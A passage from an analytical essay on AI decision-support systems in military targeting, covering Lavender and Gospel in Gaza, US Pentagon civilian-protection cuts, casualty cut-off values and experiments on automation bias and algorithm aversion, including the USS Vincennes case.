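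Suppose the software nominates 40 targets an hour, and five analysts each need half an hour to check one. Together they can check ten an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 240 nominations are waiting. To keep up, the headquarters must find 15 more analysts, cut each check to seven and a half minutes, or discard three-quarters of the nominations. The software does not force it to shorten the checks, but Klonowska thinks a state that has paid for speed is unlikely to add procedures that slow targeting down. Woodcock and Dorsey fear that once hurried checks are normal, lawyers will regard only hurried checks as feasible.

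The high output of these systems is well documented, but the evidence on how it affects checking is more mixed. Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making* cites accounts of Israeli staff who appeared to "rubber stamp" targets within seconds, but Kahn and colleagues doubt reports of this kind. Experiments on over-reliance are better controlled than press reports, although few come close to wartime conditions.

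### One building, as five reports and as a score

An invented case shows how several of these effects can combine. A headquarters has five reports about a building in a small town:

- A phone linked to a rocket unit connected twice last week to a mast that covers about forty buildings.
- A drone filmed men carrying long crates inside after dark.
- An informant, who has been right twice and wrong once, said that weapons were "next to the bakery". The town has two bakeries.
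- A two-year-old map marks the building as a flour store.
- Morning video shows people queuing at the side door, some of them with children.

A commander who read these reports would probably ask which bakery the informant meant and why people were queuing. The flour store may only be giving out food, or it may also be hiding rockets. The obvious next step is to watch the building for another day.

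Suppose that software combines the same reports, and the commander sees a card that reads "Weapons store. Score 0.87. Priority 3 of 41. Expected civilian deaths at 02:00: 1. Aircraft available in 12 minutes." Every entry may follow correctly from the data, but the card omits the second bakery and reduces the forty buildings around the mast to a small adjustment to the score. The queue, which was evidence about what the building is, now affects only the casualty estimate. That estimate is low because nobody queues at two in the morning, so the queue has become a reason to attack at night. The commander is likely to wonder whether to send the aircraft to number 3 or number 4.

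Reading the raw reports instead is not realistic for the whole list, because 41 candidates at five reports each would make 205 reports, more than any commander would read with care. If the building does hold rockets, the ranking may also have found the rockets before anyone fired them. Much of the danger here comes from the design of the card, which a military can change. A better card could list the evidence against the label and mention the second bakery.

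### Casualty cut-off values and proportionality

Dorsey worries most about numbers like the "1" on the card, because she fears that commanders will treat proportionality as a calculation. Her main example, the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, is older than today's AI. It is the highest number of expected civilian deaths, as estimated by staff, that a commander may accept in a strike without asking someone more senior. A value of zero means that any expected civilian death requires senior approval. According to *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting*, US forces reportedly used a value of 30 in the Iraq war and in the targeting of Osama bin Laden, and the Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

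The military lawyer Geoffrey Corn, whom Dorsey cites, explains that the cut-off values only determined who had to approve a strike and were never meant to determine whether it was lawful. Suppose the cut-off is five civilian deaths. A strike on one ammunition truck would probably kill four civilians, so the local commander can approve it. A strike on a headquarters directing an offensive would probably kill seven, so a general must decide. Yet four deaths may well be excessive for one truck, while seven may not be excessive for the headquarters. Proportionality requires comparing civilian harm with military advantage, which the cut-off value doesn't take into account.

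Dorsey thinks it can still displace that comparison through anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their later judgements towards it. A commander who knows that five deaths are within the limit may start by treating five as normal, when the law's starting point is that civilians should not die at all. The number can also distract from the duty to take precautions. If the ammunition truck will leave a crowded market in an hour and waiting is feasible, the commander must wait, even though four deaths would be under the limit. A count of deaths also leaves out the injured, the displaced and the people who lose their water supply. Anchoring is well known in psychology, and the cut-off values were real, but Dorsey infers, rather than measures, their effect on commanders' legal judgement.

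This habit predates AI. During the Vietnam War, US forces used the Hamlet Evaluation System to measure their progress in the countryside by indicators such as enemy presence and government control. Subjective reporting and manipulated data undermined it. A modern flagging system could go further by attaching a casualty estimate to every candidate and hiding those above the cut-off value. Staff would then work from a list of strikes that needed nobody else's permission.

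Numbers can also restrain people. If the value is zero, a commander inclined to accept ten deaths has to justify them to a general, and may decide that the target is not worth the effort. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* presents its approach to doubtful targets as mathematical formulae to show how the variables depend on each other, but warns against reducing the decision to them. Klonowska's thesis adds that software could broaden a proportionality assessment by tracing the indirect consequences of an attack, such as a hospital losing power.

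### Whether human staffs are any different

An intelligence officer who reduces 205 reports to a one-page briefing has also selected and framed them, and may have left out the second bakery. Woodcock found in her study of targeting practice that people already make such mistakes, but she objects that AI reproduces them systematically and in a form that is hard to contest. Klonowska likewise argues that human errors tend to be isolated, whereas a fault in one algorithm can spread through connected systems. They are probably right about scale, although analysts trained from the same manual can also share a blind spot. But engineers who find a software fault can correct it everywhere.

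Briefings are opaque too, since a commander cannot observe an analyst's thinking. The commander can ask how sure the analyst is and what would change the analyst's mind, but people do not always know their own reasons. Chatbots now answer questions as well, and Woodcock and Dorsey worry that the chatbots' fluent language hides the layers of computation behind it. Over several months, a commander can learn which analysts to trust on which subjects. This is harder with software that keeps changing. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers constantly adjust the data, models and interfaces, which she calls "tinkering", and that militaries usually cannot test the updated systems adequately. What staff have learned about when a system fails may therefore not apply to the current version.

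A third reply is that influencing a decision is different from making it. Frank Whitworth, as director of the US intelligence agency that runs Maven, called the Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker", in a remark that Nadibaidze quotes. JUSTICE, a journal for Jewish lawyers, carries the same defence of Israel's systems, which the military says are used only for early intelligence work. Defenders and critics both accept that the software is used early. Defenders find this reassuring because later checks remain, while critics worry that those checks cover only what the early stage let through.

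Who is right depends largely on what evidence the later checks use. If a lawyer reviews a folder that the flagging system filled, the lawyer can catch a legal error but probably won't notice that the folder omits a bakery. The check is much stronger if the headquarters sends another drone, or asks an analyst who has not seen the score to identify the building. A force could publish how often its later checks overturn a flag, and on what evidence, without revealing any individual target.

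Some would object that none of this matters if staffs with the software kill fewer civilians than staffs without it. In the Asser Institute's *[Interview] PhD researcher Taylor Woodcock*, Woodcock calls the comparison between humans and AI "seriously flawed", partly because the law regulates how people make decisions as well as the results. This is convincing as a reading of the law, since a commander who guesses correctly has still failed to verify the target, but it is less convincing as a moral argument. The rules on how to decide exist largely to protect civilians, and a family that survives because software detected it has little reason to object to how the commander decided. Assaad and Dorsey themselves accept that properly constrained AI could improve humanitarian outcomes.

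The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* suggests using the debate to re-examine the role of the human decision-maker in the law of war. That seems fair, because critics can easily end up comparing real software with an ideal commander who reads every report and has time to hesitate. Real commanders often have neither the reports nor the time, and how much they get of each depends on the institutions they serve.

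## The view that commanders and institutions determine the harm

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that whether a person or a machine makes the decision is a smaller risk than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Lewis has found that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenged, O'Connor reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). AI that simply copies existing military tasks can make the same errors faster.

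In the invented drone survey, the software flagged 585 vehicles, of which 495 were civilian. If a headquarters requires an analyst to find separate evidence for each flag before anyone plans an attack, most of those 495 errors only take up some of an analyst's time. If the headquarters treats the list as good enough to act on, the same errors can kill 495 drivers. The software is equally accurate in both cases. The harm differs because of the approval rules, the number of staff, the pace of operations and the follow-up, all of which people set.

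Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment think tank, told Newsweek that forces currently use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. Operators then have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target. The same technology could search for reasons to hold fire, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

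Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, who doubt the early reports that reviews in Gaza lasted seconds, point to procedures that require staff to trust software. Such procedures change the usual picture of automation bias, because an officer may know exactly how often a system is wrong and still approve its output because the rules require it. Training that officer to be more sceptical would achieve little unless the rules also changed.

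### What officers said about Lavender and Gospel

Gaza is the hardest test of this view, because critics blame the software there more than anywhere else. Israel has used two main systems there. Lavender marks people, and Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) marks buildings and facilities. Gospel does this "almost automatically", according to reporting summarised in The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*.

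Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described how the army used the system in the first weeks of the war. According to Fortune's (2024) summary, Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. People with high scores became potential targets. There were as many as 37,000 of them at one point, and many were very junior.

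The officers said about 10 percent of the marks were errors, and that some of these fell on people with only a loose connection to a militant group or none. The army still gave sweeping approval to use the lists, without requiring anyone to examine the raw intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. Another system, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men and showed when they had entered their family homes. The army usually attacked them there, at night.

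Two of the officers also described how many bystanders the army was willing to kill. The limit was 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative, according to the extracts that the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published. When the target was a Hamas battalion commander, one officer said, "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

The Israeli military says that people make the key decisions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported this position, and The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported it again in 2026. Much of what the officers said is compatible with that position, because they mostly described how little they had to check before approving a strike.

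The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the military turned to Gospel when its prepared list of targets ran low, because the system could quickly supply hundreds more. It also reported that the military's top leaders disagreed about the quality of the resulting intelligence.

### Which harms came from the software

If the officers' account is right, the software contributed to the harm most clearly by marking the wrong people. Fortune reports that the training data included some civil defence workers, so the model may have learned to treat their habits as signs of militancy. Even this error involved human choices. Engineers selected the data, and someone set the score at which a person became a potential target. A higher cut-off would have produced a shorter list, probably with a smaller share of errors.

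The army chose how much staff and time to give the reviews, and the length of the list alone did not force them to be short. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or 23 days for 100 analysts working eight-hour shifts. Some targets would have moved or gone into hiding in that time, and the army may have thought the longer reviews would take too much staff and time.

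The army also decided to attack men in their homes. "Where's Daddy?" alerted it when a man was with his family, and it could have treated the same alert as a reason to wait until he left. An officer told Abraham that the army bombed people in their homes "as a first option" because it was easier. The limit of 15 or 20 deaths had even less to do with Lavender's accuracy, since it would have allowed the same number of neighbours and children to be killed even if the list of junior militants had been flawless.

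A calculation with invented numbers shows how much these choices could matter. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes on marked men at home. Ten of the men are not militants, and each strike also kills five civilian bystanders, which is far below the reported limit. In total, 510 civilians die. If the software made no errors, the army would carry out only 90 strikes, and 450 civilians would die. If the army kept the faulty list but waited until the men were away from home, and each strike then killed one bystander, 110 would die. In this example, the rule about where to attack affects the number of deaths more than the software's errors do if a strike at home kills two or more bystanders on average.

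Bad data and a permissive limit can also make each other worse. Human Rights Watch (2024) questioned whether the phone-tower data that an Israeli tool used to monitor evacuations was accurate enough to inform military decisions. If such a tool showed that three-quarters of a building's residents had left when only half had, a strike expected to kill 15 people would kill about 30, even though the officer who approved it had kept to the limit.

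Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak put more of the blame on the system itself. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, they argue that Lavender's design builds in harm to civilians. This is a reasonable objection to treating Lavender as a neutral tool, because a system meant to list every suspected member of an armed group, however junior, suits a policy of killing junior members much better than one of attacking a few senior commanders. But an institution ordered that design, so the objection extends responsibility to the people who specified and built the system and leaves little with the algorithm.

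The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* defends the military. It argues that commanders need to estimate civilian deaths in order to reduce them, so making the estimate is not evidence of wanting the deaths. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert interviewed for the article, gives the example of a building with a neighbouring house on one side and open ground on the other. The direction of attack determines whether the neighbours are in danger. The article also notes that, in Abraham's own account, a strike on someone Lavender had marked still had to pass a check of expected civilian harm. It concludes that the important dispute is about the limits and the reliability of the estimates. Critics and defenders of the army therefore agree that the software's effect depended heavily on numbers that officers chose.

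### What has become known since 2024

The first investigation relied on six officers. In *‘NAZA’*, an article about their documentary of the same name, Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them in intelligence. The title is the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor say the film is about orders and policies, and conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional. They also say that in many cases the person the army meant to kill was not in the house. That could happen if an alert was out of date and nobody had to confirm it before the bomb fell.

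The larger number of witnesses, 24 soldiers, is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the directors had already published some of this testimony in their earlier reports. Outsiders also cannot easily check the testimony. The IDF, Israel's military, "categorically rejects" the film's allegations and points out that nobody can verify who the witnesses are or whether they served.

One allegation was that the military had approved a strike that risked killing 500 civilians. The military called this "completely false" (Ynet, *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths*, 2026). In a longer rebuttal three weeks later, it also denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the outcomes of strikes (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, 2026).

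The evidence about the number of deaths is better. Gaza's health authorities count more than 73,000 Palestinians killed, according to Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026), which also reports Israel's position that it has gone to great lengths to avoid civilian casualties. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, writes that Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a toll of about 70,000 in January 2026, after long disputing such figures.

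The number of civilians among the dead is less certain. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* used figures from a classified Israeli database of dead militants. The army confirmed that the database exists. The 83 percent figure means almost five civilians died for each militant, whereas Israeli officials generally spoke of one or two. The calculation treats anyone missing from the database as a civilian, so it depends on how complete the database is. It also can't show which deaths followed a flag from Lavender or Gospel and which followed artillery fire or an informant's tip.

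Investigations have not filled that gap. *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the military announced its first criminal investigations into troops' conduct in the Gaza war. They concern the killings of a five-year-old girl and her family and of 15 paramedics, and do not address the army's casualty limits or its use of Lavender. The strongest evidence that people's choices caused most of the harm is still testimony from officers who are anonymous but say they applied the rules themselves.

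### Checking afterwards

For Lewis, checking the answer includes finding out whether the target was correctly identified, as well as confirming that the bomb hit it. Suppose a force strikes 1,000 buildings that software flagged, and 20 of them were homes wrongly labelled as weapons stores. Pictures taken afterwards show 1,000 damaged buildings. Unless someone finds out who was inside, the force records the 20 errors as successes, and engineers may use those records to train the next version of the software.

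To find the errors, staff would have to collect reports from residents, hospitals and monitoring groups, match them to particular strikes, and trace each strike back to the flag. The force could then compare flagged targets with those that analysts found unaided, and see whether its casualty estimates were usually too low. Lewis argues that without such assessments, a military can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. These assessments also reveal human errors, so a force can start them before settling how much of a decision to attribute to the software.

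Checking helps less when commanders already expect the deaths and accept them. One officer told Abraham and Szor of hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, sometimes because he could hear a television or a crying baby, and cleared the strike anyway. If that is accurate, his commanders would have learned very little from an assessment the next day. Lewis's argument is strongest for mistakes in a force that wants to make fewer of them, but limits set beforehand matter more when a force has decided to accept the deaths.

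### The cuts to the Pentagon's civilian protection staff

After a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives in 2021, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm. In 2023 it set up the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Before an attack, specialists were to map where civilians lived, and afterwards they were to investigate reports of deaths. The Pentagon cut most of these jobs in 2025, the year before the war with Iran.

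Reports differ on the numbers. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* relies on an unreleased annual report by the centre and on two defence officials, while ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, relies mainly on current and former personnel.

| Part of the organisation | The Intercept | ProPublica |
|---|---|---|
| All civilian protection staff | No total | About 200 assigned, with around 90 percent of the mission gone |
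| The centre | 40 in January 2025, nine by the end of the year | Roughly 30 before the cuts, then a centre existing "mostly on paper" |
| Central Command's team | Ten reduced to one | Ten reduced to one, then "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran campaign |

Some of the figures differ because they count different things. The centre's fall from 40 to nine is a cut of 78 percent, while the 90 percent figure covers the whole mission, including the teams at regional commands. The Intercept's 40 includes contractors, which might explain why it is higher than ProPublica's 30. The Intercept's figures for the centre are probably better, because they come from the centre's own report. The figures for Central Command are harder to reconcile. Cooper, its chief, gave the number as one, and the refilled posts may have been temporary or outside the official team.

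Follow-up in Iran was very limited by any of these measures. In May 2026, after US forces had used 13,629 munitions, Cooper said he was aware of one active civilian casualty investigation. The monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. The Pentagon had also abandoned a database meant to track civilian harm, and officials told The Intercept that the remaining staff could not investigate major cases such as the Minab school strike.

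The centre was developing its own AI tools while it was losing its staff. One used the Maven Smart System to give commanders a fuller picture of the civilians in an area, and a defence official said it offered a "better layer of protection". Another, an AI assistant, reduced the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army exercise. The report's figure measures only speed, and someone still has to check whether the faster assessments are right. But the tools support the view that the same platform can serve different purposes, depending on what its owners ask for.

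It is much harder to show that the cuts caused deaths. Current and former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen or Iran. One official told The Intercept that the Pentagon's leaders would have sidelined even a fully staffed centre. Opponents of the programme had argued that the law of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. The clearest loss is of information, because with only one active investigation, the Pentagon has little basis for judging how often Maven's flags led to the wrong target, or for defending the system if they rarely did.

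Political orders can also change the scale of killing without any new software. ProPublica reports that the Trump administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. US strikes in Somalia rose from 21 in 2024 to at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term. ProPublica cites only policy to explain the increase.

### Whether more targets lead to looser rules

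Ben Daniel disputes this argument's assumption that people choose the rules independently of the software. According to an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, about 48 hours into the Gaza war the chief of staff told the Israeli cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff explained that the list of approved targets was not that long. Netanyahu replied, "I don't care about targets. Bring down buildings."

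Ben Daniel argues that AI removed this obstacle. By November 10, 2023, the army said it had struck 15,000 targets in 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Leaders wanted more destruction than the old procedures could sustain, and software let officers approve it as thousands of separate strikes, each with its own legal justification. Ben Daniel adds that the number of unintended victims grew as Israeli bombs became more accurate, because precision became an argument for using more force.

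The cabinet exchange can also support the opposite conclusion. Netanyahu made his demand before the extra targets existed, and a leader who says he does not care about targets might have bombed without them. One reservist, quoted in the London Review of Books' *Kill Lists*, blamed the commanders, who he said "just bombed". The army struck about 750 targets a day in the first two days and about 410 a day over the following 33. If the counts are comparable, the software did not push the bombing above its initial rate, though it may have kept the rate from falling much further when the prepared list ran out.

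Even so, the objection is right that a limit on deaths per strike permits more deaths in total when there are more strikes, and a focus on rules can miss this. Suppose an army allows up to five civilian deaths in each attack. If its staff can prepare ten targets a day, the rule permits up to 50 deaths a day. If software raises the number of targets to 400, the same rule permits up to 2,000 a day. No commander has relaxed the rule, and a lawyer who reviews the strikes one at a time will see no change.

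The software may also influence what leaders count as success. Feldstein thinks they have confused speed and scale with victory, and a system that displays the number of targets struck makes that mistake easier. But leaders still choose whether to stop or widen the definition of a target when the list runs low. By July 2026, according to the sources cited by O'Connor, Cooper was reporting that the list of designated targets in Iran was mostly exhausted.

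An institution that takes the objection seriously can set its limits before a war and apply some of them to the whole campaign. It could cap expected civilian deaths per day or week, or require a new decision from political leaders after a set number of strikes. It could also tie the number of targets a headquarters may approve to the number of people available to check them, so that faster software would not automatically lead to more attacks.

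## Do people still judge what the machine flags?

A rule that ties the number of approved targets to the number of people checking them protects civilians only if the checkers catch mistakes. A reviewer with automation bias may accept the machine's output when it is wrong, for example by confirming the label "missile launcher" on a truck full of irrigation pipe. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, where a reviewer may reject correct output, such as a warning that there is a family in the house.

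The legal and ethical debate is mostly about automation bias. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) criticises scholars for assuming, often without evidence, that targeting staff approve whatever the software recommends without scrutiny. It adds that people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. Experiments with cadets and serving personnel now provide some of the missing evidence.

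### The West Point experiment

Kahn and colleagues tested cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the participants with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They could identify an aircraft's side by the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with seven or ten seconds to answer and some of the features partly or completely hidden. They then received advice and could keep or change their answer.

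The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and the advice was either right or wrong. These variations made eight conditions. In the ninth, participants learned that they could not reach their team, and their first answer stood. Kahn and colleagues recorded a "switch" whenever the final answer differed from the first.

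The error count includes only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could see enough of the aircraft in those rounds to check the advice themselves.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not follow correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

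The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the advice was correct and could not mislead anyone. The last row is a better guide to what happens when a system makes a mistake, because it covers only trials with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Wrong advice changed a cadet's answer about one time in 12, and a civilian's almost one time in five.

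The high rates of rejected advice are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians in this respect. But "not followed" only means "did not switch", and the analysis seems to include trials in which the cadet had no reason to switch because they had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should be about 524 easier trials with AI advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them.

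After a rough correction for how often each group's first answers were already right, the cadets seem to have been better than the civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice. About half of the cadets' trials, 258, would have had correct advice, and the cadets switched in 29 of them. If their first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in the practice rounds, they had a mistake to correct in only 59 of the 258 trials, and they corrected about half of these. The same calculation for the civilians, who scored 52 percent in practice, gives 382 mistakes, of which they corrected 78, or a fifth. The cadets probably did worse under time pressure than in practice, but even at 65 percent accuracy they would have corrected about a third of their mistakes. On these assumptions, the 44 percent is weak evidence of distrust of AI.

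The civilians scored 52 percent in practice, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people who are guessing have little judgement to give up. The cadets may have resisted wrong advice partly because they could recognise the aircraft. Practice scores did not explain the difference between the groups in the statistical analysis, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The cadets also paid more attention than civilians did to how well tested the adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of cases when the adviser, human or AI, was well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was not, while civilians switched in 11.7 and 11.4 percent. The cadets' habit is sensible, but it makes a reviewer's vigilance depend on whether the claims about testing are true.

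Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training may explain the results, but they did not test this. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other factors, and cadets differ from other students in many ways besides their training. The cadets were volunteers who had never had to make such a decision in combat, and nobody died if they were wrong. The civilians had answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when the public had less experience with AI.

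The experiment also could not test errors of omission, in which people do nothing because the system gave no alert. Every participant at West Point had to look at every aircraft before receiving any advice, so nobody could miss one because the software had not flagged it. This is a serious gap for flagging systems, because when software marks the people it detects in a neighbourhood, staff may assume an unmarked house is empty.

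### Who trusts the machine, and when

The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). People with the least background in AI switched their answers after AI advice 20 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent among people with some background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. About half of the advice was right, so these rates show how much people relied on AI, not how often they relied on it wrongly. Participants also switched more in the harder rounds.

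Senior officers say they are selective about which AI systems they trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey that asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges how far they would trust various AI systems in an imagined war with a major power. The descriptions varied nine features, such as the system's precision, its degree of autonomy and the number of civilians it killed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest number of civilian deaths reduced trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest. The highest precision raised trust by 0.11, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with people. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. But the survey measured opinions, and an officer who says AI needs human oversight may still approve a flag without looking at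 it closely after dozens of others on a night shift.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, comes closer to real targeting. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage, according to security expert Bruce Schneier's summary in *AI for Military Support* (2026). This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers simply obey the software. It is hard to reconcile with the accounts of officers who spent about 20 seconds on each name from Lavender, unless those officers were following rules that left them little to decide. Participants in an experiment also have no target quota and no commander waiting for an answer. And a soldier who hesitates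 over a strike that would kill many bystanders may be showing good judgement, whether software or a person recommended it.

Simulations have given mixed results on whether people defer to AI advice. In the two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants identified threats and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. The robot's advice made them about 20 percent less accurate. They were less willing to reverse an identification of a civilian than of an enemy, so bad advice was more likely to dissuade them from killing than to persuade them to kill. This is somewhat reassuring for civilians, but less so for soldiers who need to recognise a real threat. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* describes realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force in which people did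 not necessarily give the AI's data any weight.

These findings conflict less than they appear to, because people can distrust AI in general and still follow it when they are in doubt. Participants in the robot experiments were less confident when their first answer was wrong, and more willing to change it. An analyst may express scepticism about AI in a survey and overrule it on a clear image of a school bus, but still accept its label for a grey shape under a tree. If so, the software influences people most in the cases they find hardest to check.

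### Why a better system can get less scrutiny

The officers in Lushenko's survey trusted precise systems most, which is reasonable, but people also check such systems less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly very accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who finds mistakes every hour keeps looking for them, but after three weeks without one comes to see looking as a waste of time.

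Suppose a system produces 100 wrong flags in every 1,000, and reviewers catch 80 and miss 20. Engineers then improve it until only 25 flags in 1,000 are wrong. If the reviewers come to trust it and catch only five of those, 20 wrong flags still get through. The better software saves a lot of work but does not reduce the number of people or buildings wrongly approved as targets. These numbers are invented, and in practice the improvement might well outweigh the loss of vigilance. But a force can't assume that it will, and a test of the software alone would not reveal that reviewers were catching a smaller share of the errors.

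The kind of error also affects whether people catch it. In US Air Force trials, software that matched weapons to targets produced some bad or nonsensical options, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. A competent officer can usually spot a nonsensical option, but Kahn and colleagues point out that AI's errors now tend to be plausible, which makes them easy to miss with only an occasional glance.

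Chatbots may make this worse. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school on "cognitive surrender", in which people who use large language models spend less and less time checking the results and rely on them even when they know the results are wrong. Military staff now use the same kind of model to query platforms such as Maven, although the research was not about targeting.

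### The USS Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced air-defence system in the world. Kahn and colleagues treat the case as algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the system's correct identification. The US Department of Defense's official inquiry, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports a narrower version of that account. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and nobody had advertised that it could, but it accurately showed that the aircraft was climbing and picked up a civilian transponder signal.

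The Vincennes was in a gun battle with small Iranian boats when the airliner took off, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. A crew member was still pointing a separate identification device at the airfield. It picked up a military code, probably from a fighter on the ground, and he announced that the aircraft in the air was an F-14. Another sailor checked the airline schedule but missed the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, blames this mistake partly on the dark control room, a time zone difference and the flight's delay.

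The crew then began to report that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. One sailor repeated this over the internal circuit, eventually shouting, although his own display would have shown a steady climb. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same data on his screen but passed on the report without checking. "I had no reason to doubt them", he told the investigators. Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected data that did not fit. Cox adds a reassigned track number as another cause. When the captain, William Rogers, asked about the aircraft, he used a number that the computer had since given to an American jet, which really was descending.

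Rogers learned of the possible threat about four minutes before he fired, and had less than a minute for the final decision. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought this unlikely, because the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered the ship's warnings.

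The Vincennes crew did reject correct output, but distrust of computers hardly explains it. They believed one machine's signal, which they had matched to the wrong aircraft, and then believed each other over the radar. David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, saw the aircraft climbing, detected none of an F-14's radar emissions and correctly concluded that it was an airliner. He did not pass this on, because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its better radar, had better information.

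By contrast, Horowitz and Kahn write that faults in the Patriot air-defence missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people, in units that routinely defaulted to the automated settings. Telling crews to trust the machine more would have helped on the Vincennes but made the Patriot accidents more likely. Crews in both cases needed a quick way to check whether the particular output in front of them was right.

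### Training and interfaces that help

The simplest remedy with some experimental support is to let people form their own view before they see the machine's. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), an AI assistant gave people deceptive cues during a visual task. They followed quick cues blindly, in effect ignoring what they could see, but hesitated when a false cue came after they had already worked out what was there. Hesitating slows people down, but it is also a sign that they have noticed the contradiction.

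Every participant in the West Point study committed to an answer before receiving advice. Maven shows its yellow boxes first, so an analyst may never see the unmarked scene. The rate in a real headquarters could therefore be higher than the cadets' 8.3 percent. It would be easy to test this by showing some analysts the plain video first and comparing their error rates with those of other analysts, at least for targets that are not about to move.

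Explanations help in some respects. *Black Box Warfare* found that "explainable AI" features, which tell users about the basis of a recommendation, reduced aversion and led personnel to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. Hood (2023), in a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, found that experienced professionals were more accurate when the AI's advice was more explainable, though they still engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Letting them choose how much explanation to see also made them more accurate, whichever level they chose, and reduced their dislike of the system.

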